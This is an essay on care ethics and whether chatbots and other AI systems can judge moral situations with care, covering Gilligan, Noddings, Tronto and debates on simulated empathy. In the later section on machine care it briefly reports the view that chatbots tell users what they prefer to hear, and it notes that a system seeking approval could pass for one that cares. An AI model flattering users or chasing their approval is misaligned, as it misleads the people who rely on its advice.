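# Care ethics as a foundation for machine moral judgement

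## Care ethics and the kinds of judgement machines are asked to make

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that treat meeting the needs of particular people, within relationships, as central to morality. It took shape in the early 1980s, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings argued that the leading moral theories left out a large part of how people think well about moral questions. Those theories mostly concern what anyone ought to do in a given type of situation. A care ethicist starts with the people in the situation and asks who needs what, and from whom. Each of them is a *particular other*, a specific person with a history and needs rather than anyone who fits a description.

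Care ethics now bears on a use of machines that its founders did not have in mind. People bring family quarrels and guilty consciences to chatbots and get back something that looks a lot like a moral judgement. Whether that judgement is any good depends partly on what good moral judgement is. If it consists in applying the right principles, a system that has learned them and reasons reliably has most of what it needs. But if care ethicists are right, judgement begins earlier, with noticing what the people involved need, and a machine that exchanges text with only one of them is badly placed to do that.

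### Kohlberg, Gilligan and the Heinz dilemma

Care ethics grew out of a dispute about how to score children's answers to moral dilemmas. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how moral reasoning changes as people grow up. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes his core sample as 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. Girls were included only in later samples. Kohlberg gave the children short stories in which moral norms conflict and questioned them about what the character should do.

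The best-known story concerns a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her. The ingredients cost him $200, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz asks everyone he knows for a loan but raises only about $1,000. He begs the druggist to sell the drug more cheaply or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses because he wants to make money from his discovery. So Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Should he have stolen it?

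Kohlberg scored the reasons children gave for their answers and had little interest in whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages, which he believed were the order in which moral thinking matures.

| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it | Stealing is against the law and gets you punished |
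| 2. Individualism and exchange | It serves one's interests, or it is a fair deal | He can steal it if he wants his wife to live |
| 3. Good interpersonal relationships | It comes from love, empathy or concern for others | He is a good man who wants to save her |
| 4. Maintaining the social order | It upholds the laws and duties that keep society going | He means well, but if everyone did this there would be chaos |
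| 5. Social contract and individual rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Her right to live outranks the druggist's property |
| 6. Universal principles | It is just from every party's position | Even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife |

The top of Kohlberg's scale, stage 6, is *impartiality*, which means giving no one's interests extra weight merely because of their relationship to the judge. Crain reports that researchers found no one who reasoned consistently at this stage, and that Kohlberg dropped it from his scoring manual for the time being. A care ethicist would object to the scale's treatment of stage 3, where love and concern for the people one knows count as a young teenager's achievement, which a mature reasoner leaves behind for laws and then principles.

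Gilligan, then at Harvard like Kohlberg, thought this ordering was a mistake. Her argument in Gilligan (2005), *Images of Relationship*, a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, relies on two eleven-year-olds from the same school class. Both were bright, and neither closely fit gender stereotypes. Amy wanted to become a scientist, and Jake preferred English to maths.

Jake is sure Heinz should steal the drug. He says a life is worth more than money, and the druggist can get his thousand dollars later from rich people with cancer, but Heinz can't get his wife back. To Jake, it makes no difference whether Heinz loves her. He doesn't think the law settles the question either, because laws "have mistakes" and the judge would probably agree with Heinz. He calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". His answers were scored as a mixture of stages 3 and 4, with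 signs of emerging principled reasoning.

Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal the drug, but she doesn't think his wife should die either. She suggests that maybe he could borrow the money. She is concerned with what the theft could lead to, not with property. If Heinz steals the drug, he may go to jail, and then his wife may get sicker again with nobody to fetch her more of it. She thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk it out. As the interviewer keeps repeating the question, Amy grows less sure of herself, until she is mostly just saying that it's not right. Her answers were scored as a mixture of stages 2 and 3, a full stage below Jake's.

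On Gilligan's reading, the interviewer misunderstood Amy. He was asking whether Heinz should steal the drug, while Amy assumed that Heinz had to do something and was trying to work out what. She saw the problem as the druggist's failure to respond to a dying woman, and the remedy as making the woman's condition plain to him or to someone else who could help. Gilligan found the central insights of an ethic of care in this reasoning, but a scale calibrated to reasoning like Jake's could only rate them as immature.

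Two interviews can't support much of a conclusion, and Gilligan says she chose Amy to highlight a problem of interpretation, not to exemplify a difference between the sexes. Amy also proposes remedies that the story has already ruled out, since Heinz has tried to borrow the money and has offered to pay later. Her answer can be read as a failure to accept the terms of the exercise, or as a healthy refusal to believe that a single paragraph contains everything worth knowing about three people. The first reading seems fair if the exercise is a test of logic. But a person giving advice needs Amy's habit of doubting that the account is complete, because people do leave things out when they describe their troubles.

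Gilligan regards her interviews with pregnant women who were considering abortion, rather than the evidence from the children, as the cornerstone of the book. In a 2014 lecture printed as *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, she complains that readers rarely mention this study. She conducted it in the aftermath of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that legalised abortion across the United States, to hear how the women framed the choice. She acknowledges that the study was exploratory and that the women were not a statistical sample.

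One of them, Janet, was a 24-year-old Catholic nurse, pregnant again a few months after the birth of her first child. Her husband was out of work, and her doctor had warned that a second pregnancy so soon would leave her disabled. Janet at first wondered whether an abortion would be selfish. By the end she was judging her decision by whether it was honest and right for everyone involved, including herself. Gilligan concludes that selflessness is a poor ideal because a woman who leaves herself out when she considers the problem also evades responsibility for the decision.

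Gilligan's "different voice" joins thought to emotion and the self to its relationships. Someone reasoning in this voice asks how to act when whatever happens to one person affects the others, rather than whose rights take precedence. This reasoning need not produce a clear verdict. Collins notes in *Care Ethics* that the women Gilligan studied tended to dwell on the limits of any solution and on the conflicts it would leave unresolved.

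### Is it a woman's voice?

Many readers took Gilligan to be saying that women reason from care and men from justice. She has denied this, and says in the lecture that the association with women was not what made the voice different. Her later data were mixed. In a passage reprinted in *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, she recalls a 1988 study with Jane Attanucci in which medical students responded to Kohlberg's dilemmas. Half the men reasoned only from justice, and the other half also used care. A third of the women reasoned only from justice.

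The larger test came in 2000, when Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled the existing research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies of the same question. It covered 160 reports on care reasoning and 95 on justice reasoning. The usual measure in this kind of work is *d*:

*d* = (average score of men − average score of women) ÷ standard deviation within each sex

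Jaffee and Hyde found a *d* of −0.28 for care reasoning, where a negative value means that women scored higher, and 0.19 for justice reasoning. Both differences are in the direction people expected, and both are small. In *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005), Hyde defends the convention that 0.20 is a small effect and 0.50 a medium one. At 0.20, about 85% of the area of the two distributions overlaps. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the care result means that the average woman scores above roughly 61% of men, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

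The study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined accounted for only 16% of the variation in the care results and 17% in the justice results, so much of the disagreement between studies remains unexplained. They conclude that the research does not strongly support the claim that women predominantly use care and men predominantly use justice. A separate meta-analysis of 19 studies, *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), found that women scored higher by a similar margin, 0.25, on *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts in a description that does not highlight them.

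So there is a gap, but it is much too small to sort people by. The meta-analysis bears on Gilligan's claim about who reasons from care. It does not refute care ethics, because she also claimed that such reasoning deserves a place in mature moral thought. That claim is about what good judgement includes, and no average difference between men and women could settle it.

### From a voice to a theory

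Noddings turned the psychology into an ethics in *Caring* (1984). She treated a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", as the basic moral unit, and gave both obligations within it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces her account of moral motivation to a natural feeling for others and to the memory of having been cared for, which gives a person an ideal to live up to. She rejected universal principles as guides to action and replaced them with "engrossment", in which the one-caring takes in the other person on that person's own terms.

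The political scientist Joan Tronto thought this picture of care was too private. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) she attacked the idea of care as a women's morality, which she considered historically inaccurate and politically unwise. She and Berenice Fisher had already defined care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Critics object, with some justification, that this includes nearly every human activity. But the definition makes care a kind of work, so one can ask who does it and who avoids it. Tronto uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of those who can pay others to do their caring and then need not worry whether it goes well.

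She also divided care into four elements, which are the theory's most useful tool for examining a judgement. Suppose an old man lives alone on the third floor.

- *Attentiveness* is noticing a need, along with the features of the person's situation that matter morally. A neighbour sees that he has stopped going out to buy food.
- *Responsibility* is taking it on oneself to see that somebody meets the need. She decides not to assume that his family is dealing with it.
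- *Competence* is meeting the need well. He is diabetic, and she finds out what he can safely eat before she cooks for him.
- *Responsiveness* is checking how the person receives the care, and correcting it. He leaves the meals untouched, so she asks why, and it turns out that what he wanted was a hand on the stairs so that he could do his own shopping.

The neighbour was attentive, responsible and competent, and still got it wrong until she asked. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010), Tronto names two dangers that care is prone to: paternalism, where carers assume they know the needs of the people they look after better than those people do, and parochialism, where carers come to prefer those who are closer to them.

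Virginia Held made the most ambitious claim, presenting care ethics in *The Ethics of Care* (2006) as a moral theory that rivals Kantian ethics, which tests actions by whether everyone could act on the same principle, and utilitarianism, which tests them by their effect on total welfare. She treats care as both a practice and a value. She argues that emotions help people understand what would be best, that relationships partly constitute who people are, and that care ethics applies to markets and relations between states. She keeps a place for justice, sometimes giving justice and care separate domains and sometimes treating care as the wider framework within which people should seek justice.

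Bagnoli, in a review of *The Ethics of Care*, considers that wavering a serious weakness. She also doubts that Held has a rival theory, since several moral theories, including Kantian ethics, share a concern for particular others. Impartiality, properly understood, requires people to justify differences in treatment by relevant differences between the cases, and they can do this without ignoring the people they love. This seems right as a criticism of Held's claim to have replaced the older theories, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that a judge who fails to notice what people need will go wrong whichever theory she applies.

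### Three roles and one case

A machine can relate in several ways to the people whose affairs it judges. As an *adviser*, it counsels one person, as when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude whether she owes a friend an apology. As a *delegate*, it acts for one person, as when an AI agent with access to a man's email declines a cousin's wedding invitation and chooses what reason to give. As an *arbiter*, it decides between several people, as when one social network user reports another's post as abuse and moderation software removes it or leaves it up.

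From the standpoint of care, these roles differ in whose account reaches the system. An arbiter can take statements from both sides, if its designers allow it. An adviser usually has only one person's story. Everyone else in that story is an *absent party*, someone the judgement affects and the user describes, but who cannot speak to the system. A delegate may have just as little information, and its actions affect the absent party directly.

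An invented case shows how much this can matter. Maya and her brother share the care of their father, who has dementia. Maya tells her brother that she will no longer do her part, then asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to tell him so. She does not mention that her brother has just lost his job.

The chatbot is her adviser here, and her brother and father are absent parties. If she then had it write and send a message to her brother, it would become her delegate. If she and her brother asked it together to settle the quarrel, it would be their arbiter, and the news about the job would probably come out quickly.

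Someone who reasons like Jake will see a conflict between Maya's right to her own life and a fair division of labour between two adult children. Someone who reasons like Amy will want to know who is going to be with the father next week, and whether the brother and sister have really talked. Gilligan would add that Maya's exhaustion, if she is exhausted, matters too, and that calling her selfish explains nothing. The missing fact would help all of them, though it could count for or against Maya. A man out of work may have more time to give his father, but he also has less money to pay for help, and he may have been in no state to hear that he was now on his own.

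## The argument that good judgement rests on attention to particular people

A friend of Maya's family would probably ask how her brother was doing before giving any opinion about who was in the wrong. Care ethicists think moral judgement starts with questions like this one, and that people ask them because they care about the answer. The argument has no canonical version. Its parts are scattered through the work of Simone Weil, Iris Murdoch, Nel Noddings and some later philosophers, and they fit together like this:

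1. To judge a case well, a person has to see which of its features matter.
2. No list of rules can do this seeing for her.
3. It comes from attention to the people involved, and concern for them is what keeps the attention going.
4. Their responses correct the mistakes she makes.

Moral competence rests on care. *Moral competence* means giving morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Giving appropriate answers by luck or by copying them is only *moral performance*.

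Care enters the argument at premise 3, which is also the easiest premise to attack.

### Seeing what matters

In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), the philosopher Lawrence Blum imagines John and Joan sitting on a full subway train, near a woman who is standing with heavy shopping bags. John sees the woman but doesn't notice that she is uncomfortable, while Joan notices straight away.

John may have excellent principles. If Joan nudged him, he might reason flawlessly from the duty to help others to the conclusion that he should give up his seat. But nothing has prompted him to start reasoning. Murdoch, a British philosopher and novelist, made the general point when she wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see."

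The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes three of the ways a person can fall short on Murdoch's view. She may not notice that anything calls for her attention, as happens with John. She may notice and try to attend, but keep returning to thoughts of herself or an old resentment. Or she may keep her mind on the other person and still see a fantasy of him.

Whether this "seeing" is literally perception is disputed. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that cognitive processes mostly explain the experimental evidence others offer for an attention-based account of moral perception. Premise 1 is true either way, since John goes wrong whether he fails to perceive the woman's discomfort or fails to think of it. But Toribio's view is more favourable to a system that only reads, because if noticing discomfort is a kind of thinking, the system could perhaps do it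 from a written description.

### Can rules do the noticing?

Carse (1991), in *The 'Voice of Care'*, uses the instruction "be kind" to show how little guidance a rule gives by itself. Kind people help strangers pick up groceries they have dropped, but sometimes the offer is meddlesome, and the instruction doesn't specify when. A more detailed rule might, but someone would still have to recognise which occasions it covers. Judgement can't consist entirely of rules, because applying a rule takes judgement, a regress Kant himself recognised.

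Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends *particularism*, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he argues that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. A man who has borrowed a book from a friend normally has a reason to give it back to her. But if he finds out that she stole it from the library, Dancy says he has no reason at all to return it to her, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one.

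The regress worries Kantians less than one might expect, because the better ones never thought that principles were self-applying. Barbara Herman, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), agrees that nobody can test an act against Kant's principle without already knowing which facts about the act to include in the test. She thinks this knowledge comes from rules that people learn as children, which she calls *rules of moral salience*. The rules make certain facts stand out as needing a justification, such as that an act would hurt or deceive someone, but they don't lay down duties. They can also be bad rules. Someone who grew up thinking that servants' pain doesn't count has learned to overlook it, and the Kantian idea that every person matters as an end gives her grounds to correct what she learned. On this account, John has either never learned a rule that makes strangers' discomfort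 stand out, or has learned it badly.

Onora O'Neill defends principles differently. She accepts that no algorithm leads from a principle to an act. She treats principles as constraints, and practical judgement as finding an act that satisfies several of them at once, as when a doctor has to be both truthful and gentle with a frightened patient. She also denies that abstraction is sinister, because omitting a detail from a principle doesn't imply that the detail is unimportant. For example, a principle against neglecting one's dependants can leave out dementia without implying that it doesn't matter.

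A particularist will say that Herman's rules only flag what is usually relevant. An adviser can learn from them to consider the circumstances of Maya's brother, but not whether his losing his job makes her decision harder or easier on him. The adviser also has to recognise that a face is weary before applying a rule about weariness. This reply seems right. The particularist has less to say against O'Neill, because she leaves so much to judgement that they barely disagree.

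Dancy's argument is weaker than it looks, though. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge pointed out in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. "Return what you borrow to the lender, unless she stole it" gives the right answer about the library book. Dancy can reply that there will always be another exception. He may be right, but an adviser could still do very well with a long list of exceptions that covered nearly every case.

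So premise 2 is true if it means that judging by rules requires some skill in recognising cases, but doubtful if it means that rules contribute little to that skill. Even Carse keeps a role for principles, as reminders of what may be at stake and as a check on carers who pursue another person's good too eagerly.

Dancy's argument also supports care ethics less than its defenders might like, because it concerns situations and would work just as well if the borrower and the lender were two companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the particularity of situations from the particularity of persons, which matters more to both Murdoch and care ethicists. Care ethicists therefore need premise 3 to get from the claim that cases differ to the conclusion that good judgement rests on attention to particular people.

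### Where attention comes from

Weil was a French philosopher and mystic who died in 1943. In her essay *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, published in English after her death (Weil, 1951), she describes attention as a kind of waiting in which a person suspends her own thought so that the object can enter it. She thinks bad translations and absurd answers in geometry happen because the mind has seized on an idea too early and is no longer open to the truth.

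For Weil, loving one's neighbour just means being able to ask him "What are you going through?", and seeing him as a man rather than "a unit in a collection". She writes that pity and warmth of heart are not enough, and that most people who think they can attend to a sufferer are mistaken. She even thinks people can train this capacity on Latin prose, which has no needs for them to respond to. In her account, the desire that drives attention is for truth, and in the end for God.

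Murdoch adopted the idea but left God out. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law, M, finds her son's wife, D, vulgar and juvenile and thinks her son has married beneath him, but she behaves so well that nobody could guess. Murdoch then supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that nothing M does can affect her. M begins to suspect herself of snobbery and jealousy, and she looks again. D now seems to her refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than juvenile.

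D hasn't changed, and M needn't have learned any new facts about her. M has given up an opinion that it suited her to hold. Murdoch calls this kind of attention "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality" and takes it to be the mark of a moral agent. It is hard to think of a rule that would have changed M's opinion in the same way. "Do not mistake spontaneity for rudeness" is good advice, but M would have agreed with it even while she was misjudging D.

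Noddings explains why concern for someone should help a carer perceive that person better. She pairs engrossment, or taking in the other person, with *motivational displacement*, in which the carer's motives shift from her own projects to the other person's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this displacement as setting selfish motives aside to act on the other's behalf. A father who wants his daughter to understand fractions, and not just finish her homework, watches her face for the moment when she gets lost instead of looking only at the page.

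Little (1995), in *Seeing and Caring*, makes two separate claims in support of this argument. The first is that caring about people makes someone reliably aware of what matters in a situation, a role she calls pivotal but contingent. The second, stronger claim is that nobody can understand moral concepts for themselves without certain emotions and motives.

*Attending to the Full Moral Landscape* (Beck, 2023) illustrates the stronger claim with the example of torture. Someone can see that torture is painful without seeing that it is evil, because seeing it as evil means taking the pain as a reason not to do it. An observer who knew every physical, psychological and social fact about a torture chamber but cared about nothing in it would therefore still lack some moral knowledge.

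This relies on *motivational internalism*, the thesis that anyone who recognises a moral reason has at least some motivation to act on it. Beck notes that Little takes the thesis for granted. It is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* lists some feminist philosophers among its critics. Ordinary cases also count against it. A severely depressed woman, for example, may know that she ought to ring her mother and feel no motivation to do it.

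If internalism is false, the stronger claim is in trouble. The contingent one isn't, because it only says that people who care tend to notice more. (Whether a machine could grasp moral concepts without caring is a separate question.)

Quigley (2015), in *Caring and the Apprehension of Value*, looks for evidence in psychopaths, who tend not to grasp that rules against harm exist to protect people's welfare. The standard test is whether people think an act would still be wrong if those in charge allowed it. Most people, including young children, say hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class wouldn't. James Blair found in 1995 that a small group of psychopathic patients did not make this distinction. But Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested a larger group of prisoners in 2012 with a different version of the task, and the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their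 performance. This evidence is weak support for premise 3 at best.

### The manipulator and the museum thief

Murdoch invented a strong counterexample to premise 3. In her novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), Julius King cannot love anyone but is extremely good at reading people. He sees exactly where his friends are vain and uses their vanity to hurt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his attention may be accurate without being just or loving. If Julius can see this much about his friends without caring about them, then seeing people accurately doesn't require concern for them.

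Counting only loving attention as attention would save the premise by making it true by definition, but it would no longer describe who notices what. Julius may see only weaknesses, but that isn't true of manipulators in general. A con man who preys on widows may understand their loneliness better than their own children do. If he wrote down what he had noticed, a kind neighbour who found the notes could use them to help.

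A better reply is that Julius looks only at people who interest him and stops when he has what he wants, so he has no reason to notice the tired woman on the train. Concern keeps people looking even when they have nothing to gain. This reply is about how reliably people pay attention, and it fits Little's view that the role of caring is contingent.

It also means that other motives could sustain the same attention. A nurse who dislikes a diabetic patient may still examine his feet properly every day, out of duty or professional pride. A Kantian would say that she shows more clearly than Joan does what sustains good attention, because hers doesn't depend on whom she likes.

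Concern can also fail. In the 1981 essay *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty*, Herman imagines someone who sees a man struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, and immediately wants to help him. The helper notices the man's difficulty but misses the more important fact that he is probably stealing a painting. The helper needed one of Herman's rules. Quigley also concedes that biases plague caring emotions. He recommends caring about the interests of everyone involved from the position of someone affiliated with none of them.

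Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Concern is probably what most often keeps people's attention on others for their own sake, but other things can too, and concern works better alongside some rules.

### Who corrects the carer?

Murdoch's story of M and D has a gap, because she asks her readers to suppose that M's new opinion of D is true while recognising that it might not have been. M may have come to see D accurately, or she may have grown sentimental about a daughter-in-law she no longer has to deal with. M can't settle which by examining her own mind, and she can't ask D, who is no longer there.

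Premise 4 is meant to fill this gap. Noddings thinks that caring is incomplete until the other person receives it, and Tronto's responsiveness depends on how that person takes the help. By leaving his meals untouched, the old man gave his neighbour information that she couldn't have got by thinking harder about him. Murdoch has no equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her attentive person doesn't actively engage in a reciprocal relationship with the person she attends to, and that this fits badly with much of care ethics.

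M does correct herself, however, so an outside response isn't the only remedy for error, and it isn't always a good one. People sometimes like what is bad for them, and a man with a drinking problem may be grateful to the friend who buys the next round. The response is usually better evidence of what the person needs than the carer's guesses, but she still has to interpret it.

The premise also applies only to people who can answer. If a judgement affects three people and only one of them is present, that person can correct only the part that concerns them.

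### Three senses of "foundation"

The conclusion was that moral competence *rests on* care, and this could mean at least three things.

The argument could be about how people acquire competence. Perhaps children learn to notice others' needs because somebody noticed theirs. That is plausible, but none of the four premises is about childhood, and practice in caring for some people may not help with caring for others. Murdoch briefly mentions another mother, an inarticulate and unselfish woman with a large family, and denies that her example illuminates goodness. Jamieson, in *Are some mothers compulsively good?*, finds this perplexing, since looking after so many people would seem to demand loving attention every day. She raises the possibility that this mother's goodness doesn't extend as widely as M's. The mother knows her own children very well, but might still be hopeless with a daughter-in-law.

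The way a skill is learned also doesn't determine what is needed to use it later. Someone who learned to cook from her grandmother can cook without her grandmother there. A language model learned from text by people, many of whom cared about the people they wrote about. It might have learned to notice some of what they noticed without having the concern that led them to notice it.

The conclusion could instead be about detection, meaning how a judge finds the morally relevant facts. The argument supports this reading, because the defenders of its premises can show only that human judges who care tend to find more of what matters and that they find out sooner when they are wrong.

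The most ambitious reading is that care makes a judgement right. The philosopher Michael Slote holds a view of this kind, on which an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. The four premises don't support this reading, because care may be the best way to find out that an act is wrong without being what makes it wrong. If it is wrong of Maya to stop helping, the reason is presumably something about her father's needs, her brother's situation or what she had promised, and it would be just as wrong if a heartless observer were the first to point it out.

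### Does machine learning suit care ethics?

The technology writer David Weinberger has argued that machine learning and care ethics have something in common. A conventional program follows rules its programmers wrote. A machine learning model finds patterns in many examples, and these patterns can be too intricate for anyone to state.

Weinberger imagines a model that predicts house prices from data on tens of thousands of sales, including the number of bedrooms, the distance to a pleasant café and perhaps the local birds. Older generalisations were useful because they left out most of these details, so people could understand them and apply them by hand. The model keeps and uses those details. Care ethicists, he says, likewise refuse to strip away the details of a case to make it fit a simple rule.

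He grants that the model cares about nothing. His main claim is about culture. Just as clocks once led people to think of the universe as clockwork, living with machines that get results from particular cases resistant to general rules may make people readier to accept an ethics that starts from such cases. He acknowledges that this is a guess.

The likeness itself is shallower than it looks. Suppose *x* is everything in the model's record of a house, and *f* is the function it has learned. Then the predicted price is

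*p* = *f*(*x*)

The model gives the same price to any two houses with the same recorded features *x*, even if they differ in ways that nobody wrote down. Adding more features makes such pairs rarer, but the model still treats all houses that fit the same description alike. Treating people this way is what Weil objected to, because it reduces the sufferer to a unit in a collection. Care ethics concerns the particular person, including what a database leaves out about her.

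The objection is a good one against the house-price model but less decisive against a chatbot. Human beings also work from descriptions and past cases, and when M revised her opinion of D she used words like "spontaneous", which she had learned from other people. But while D was still around, M could have found out something that wasn't in the description, which the house-price model can't do. A chatbot can do it by asking. It can then base its answer on a detail that no other user has given it, although the way it responds to that detail still comes from patterns across many other people's cases.

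Machine learning also bears on the argument. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled with a verdict. It learned to classify new cases without being given a moral principle. Guarini was more doubtful that a system could revise its verdicts without something like principles. Modern language models handle far richer descriptions than his network did.

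This supports premise 2, because it suggests that a system can learn distinctions from examples without anyone writing them down as rules. But it also weakens the step to premise 3. Care ethicists tend to argue that since rules can't supply the ability to see these distinctions, concern must. Learning from a very large number of cases could also supply it, a possibility Weil and Murdoch had no reason to consider.

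### What to notice in Maya's case

Maya's message to the chatbot mentions a father with dementia, a brother, an arrangement to share the work and her decision to end that arrangement. The premises suggest that a good adviser would want to know several things before telling her whether she was wrong.

| What to notice | Would a written rule flag it? | Who could correct a mistake about it? |
|---|---|---|
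| Who will look after the father next week | Yes, since he depends on the arrangement | Maya or her brother |
| How worn out Maya is | Partly: a rule can prompt the question but can't read the answer | Maya |
| Whether she meant to stop for good, or wanted her brother to see that she was struggling | Hardly | Maya, perhaps only after some thought |
| How things are with her brother | Yes, if the rule says to ask about people who are absent | Her brother, and Maya as far as she knows |
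| What the father himself would like | Yes | The father, on a good day |

Herman's side has a strong case here. A short checklist would cover most of the table, and a chatbot could go through it every time. The list would help least with working out what Maya meant. "I can't do this any more" might express a considered decision or the end of a very bad week, and telling which requires attention to how this particular woman says it.

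Maya's message doesn't mention her brother's job, so the chatbot can't learn about it by reading more attentively. It has to ask. Weil's question is a good one to begin with, and Maya's answer would show how she is. The chatbot could then ask what her brother is going through. She may mention the job at once, having left it out because she thought it irrelevant. She may also say that he's fine, because she is angry with him or hasn't asked him lately.

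If Maya says her brother is fine, the chatbot has no way to check. She can correct anything it gets wrong about her, but her brother can't correct what it gets wrong about him, because he doesn't know the conversation is taking place. The chatbot could at least suggest that she ring him before she decides whether she owes him an apology.

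## Whether a system must care in order to judge with care

Maya might want the chatbot to judge whether she was wrong to tell her brother that she was stopping. She might also want somebody to be sorry that things have got so bad. Whether a machine can do either depends on what "care" means, and care ethicists use the word in at least three senses.

### Motive, practice and relationship

Care can be a *motive*, as when someone acts out of concern for another person. Slote needs this reading, because in his theory an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of empathic concern. Care can also be a *practice*, judged by how well it meets people's needs. Tronto's four elements describe a practice, and none of them is a feeling. The political theorist Daniel Engster likewise defines care in *The Heart of Justice* (2007) by its aims, such as helping people meet their vital needs and avoid suffering,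 and by whether the helper is attentive, responsive and respectful. A nurse who feels little for her patients can meet that definition.

Finally, care can be a *relationship* that the other person helps to complete. Noddings's *Caring* says that W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W cares for X. A baby can supply this recognition by settling down and smiling, so it needn't be gratitude.

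Noddings also requires the motive, since her first condition includes engrossment and motivational displacement. Her second condition requires the care to be real too, because nobody can recognise something that isn't there. If a chatbot doesn't care about Maya, her belief that it does won't put them in a caring relation. Held, whose view falls between those of Noddings and Tronto, treats care as a practice but thinks its standards cover the carer's motives as well as their effectiveness.

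Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, so if care is a motive, nobody can say for certain whether a chatbot cares. Asking it doesn't help, because it learned to write about feelings from people who had them. One could define motive more loosely and say that a system cares about Maya if it reliably promotes her good. But a system that aims for her approval will behave the same way much of the time.

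If care is a practice, inner states matter much less, and we can judge the system by what happened to Maya and her father. Responsibility is the difficult element for a chatbot, because it can tell Maya to find a day centre but can't commit to making sure her father gets there on Tuesday. *Why care resists coding* raises a similar problem about medical AI, which isn't answerable in the way that someone with a role in the clinic is. Its makers could answer for it instead, if the law or their customers required them to.

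Practice accounts can also require more than results. *Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) draws on the care ethicist Maurice Hamington, for whom good care consists largely of humble inquiry, inclusive connection and responsive action. A chatbot might be capable of the inquiry. But on this account carers also rely on their bodies and on felt contact with others, and Respess doubts that robots can share experience in that way.

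If care is a relationship, Maya's feeling of being cared for isn't enough to establish it under Noddings's definition, but it could be under a looser one that considers only how she receives the help.

### The case that machine care is only simulated

Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’* reports a panel at which Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, described chatbot empathy as "a kind of simulation of empathy". She said nobody on the other side of the screen cares about the user. She also thinks chatbots are bad sources of advice because they don't care about anything, don't track the truth, and tell people whatever they prefer to hear.

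Her Oxford colleague Caroline Green makes a broader claim. Green, in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, writes that care is a relationship that exists in presence, trust and small acts of recognition, and that no technology can replicate it. She worries that people who accept that technology can "care" will come to expect less of care, so that human company becomes optional for those who depend on it most. (She also suspects AI companies of borrowing the language of care to serve their own interests.)

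Green appeals to what anyone who has given or received care knows, and offers little further argument. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, look for reasons why better engineering wouldn't make AI empathic. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* separates empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. According to that article, AI is likely to do well at cognitive empathy, but current systems lack the other two.

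Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* later summarises the 2021 argument from the authors' perspective. In this argument, emotional intelligence is hard to mechanise partly because emotions have biological roots, and partly because simulated emotion is "strategic". "Strategic" could mean that a system produces sympathetic words for their effect on the listener, and would produce them whether or not it felt anything.

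Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and one of the three, had given a reason why this should affect judgement in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). She argued that a doctor's emotional response to a patient guides what the doctor notices and asks about, and that patients tell more to a doctor who seems moved by what they say. If she is right, a system without emotional empathy will tend to miss facts, and researchers can test this prediction.

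Another objection would apply even if the system missed nothing. Stuff's *empathetic ai has more to do psychopathy* (2024) argues that simulated empathy treats people in need as objects, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens to them. This is a serious objection to an institution that takes the listener away, such as a care home that replaces its evening staff with a chatbot, because the institution has decided that its residents can do without being heard. The objection is weaker against Maya's own use of a chatbot at two in the morning, when everyone she could ring is asleep.

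Friendship would require even more. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept that software doesn't love its users, but they put more weight on the converse claim that nobody can sensibly be a friend to software, because it has no good of its own to care about. Kate Darling, a roboticist whom they discuss, points out that people have long had valuable relationships with pets, though these relationships are also unequal. The dispute settles little about advice, since few people consider whether they could be friends with a solicitor before listening to her.

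### Can a judgement be sound whatever moves the judge?

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, is about how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They set aside the question of whether AI can have empathy. They suggest that more people may flourish if more feel heard and understood. When they talked with ChatGPT, it didn't avoid strangers, tire of sympathising, favour one group over another or bend the rules of fairness for the person it was comforting. These were informal trials, so they are weak evidence that chatbots are impartial.

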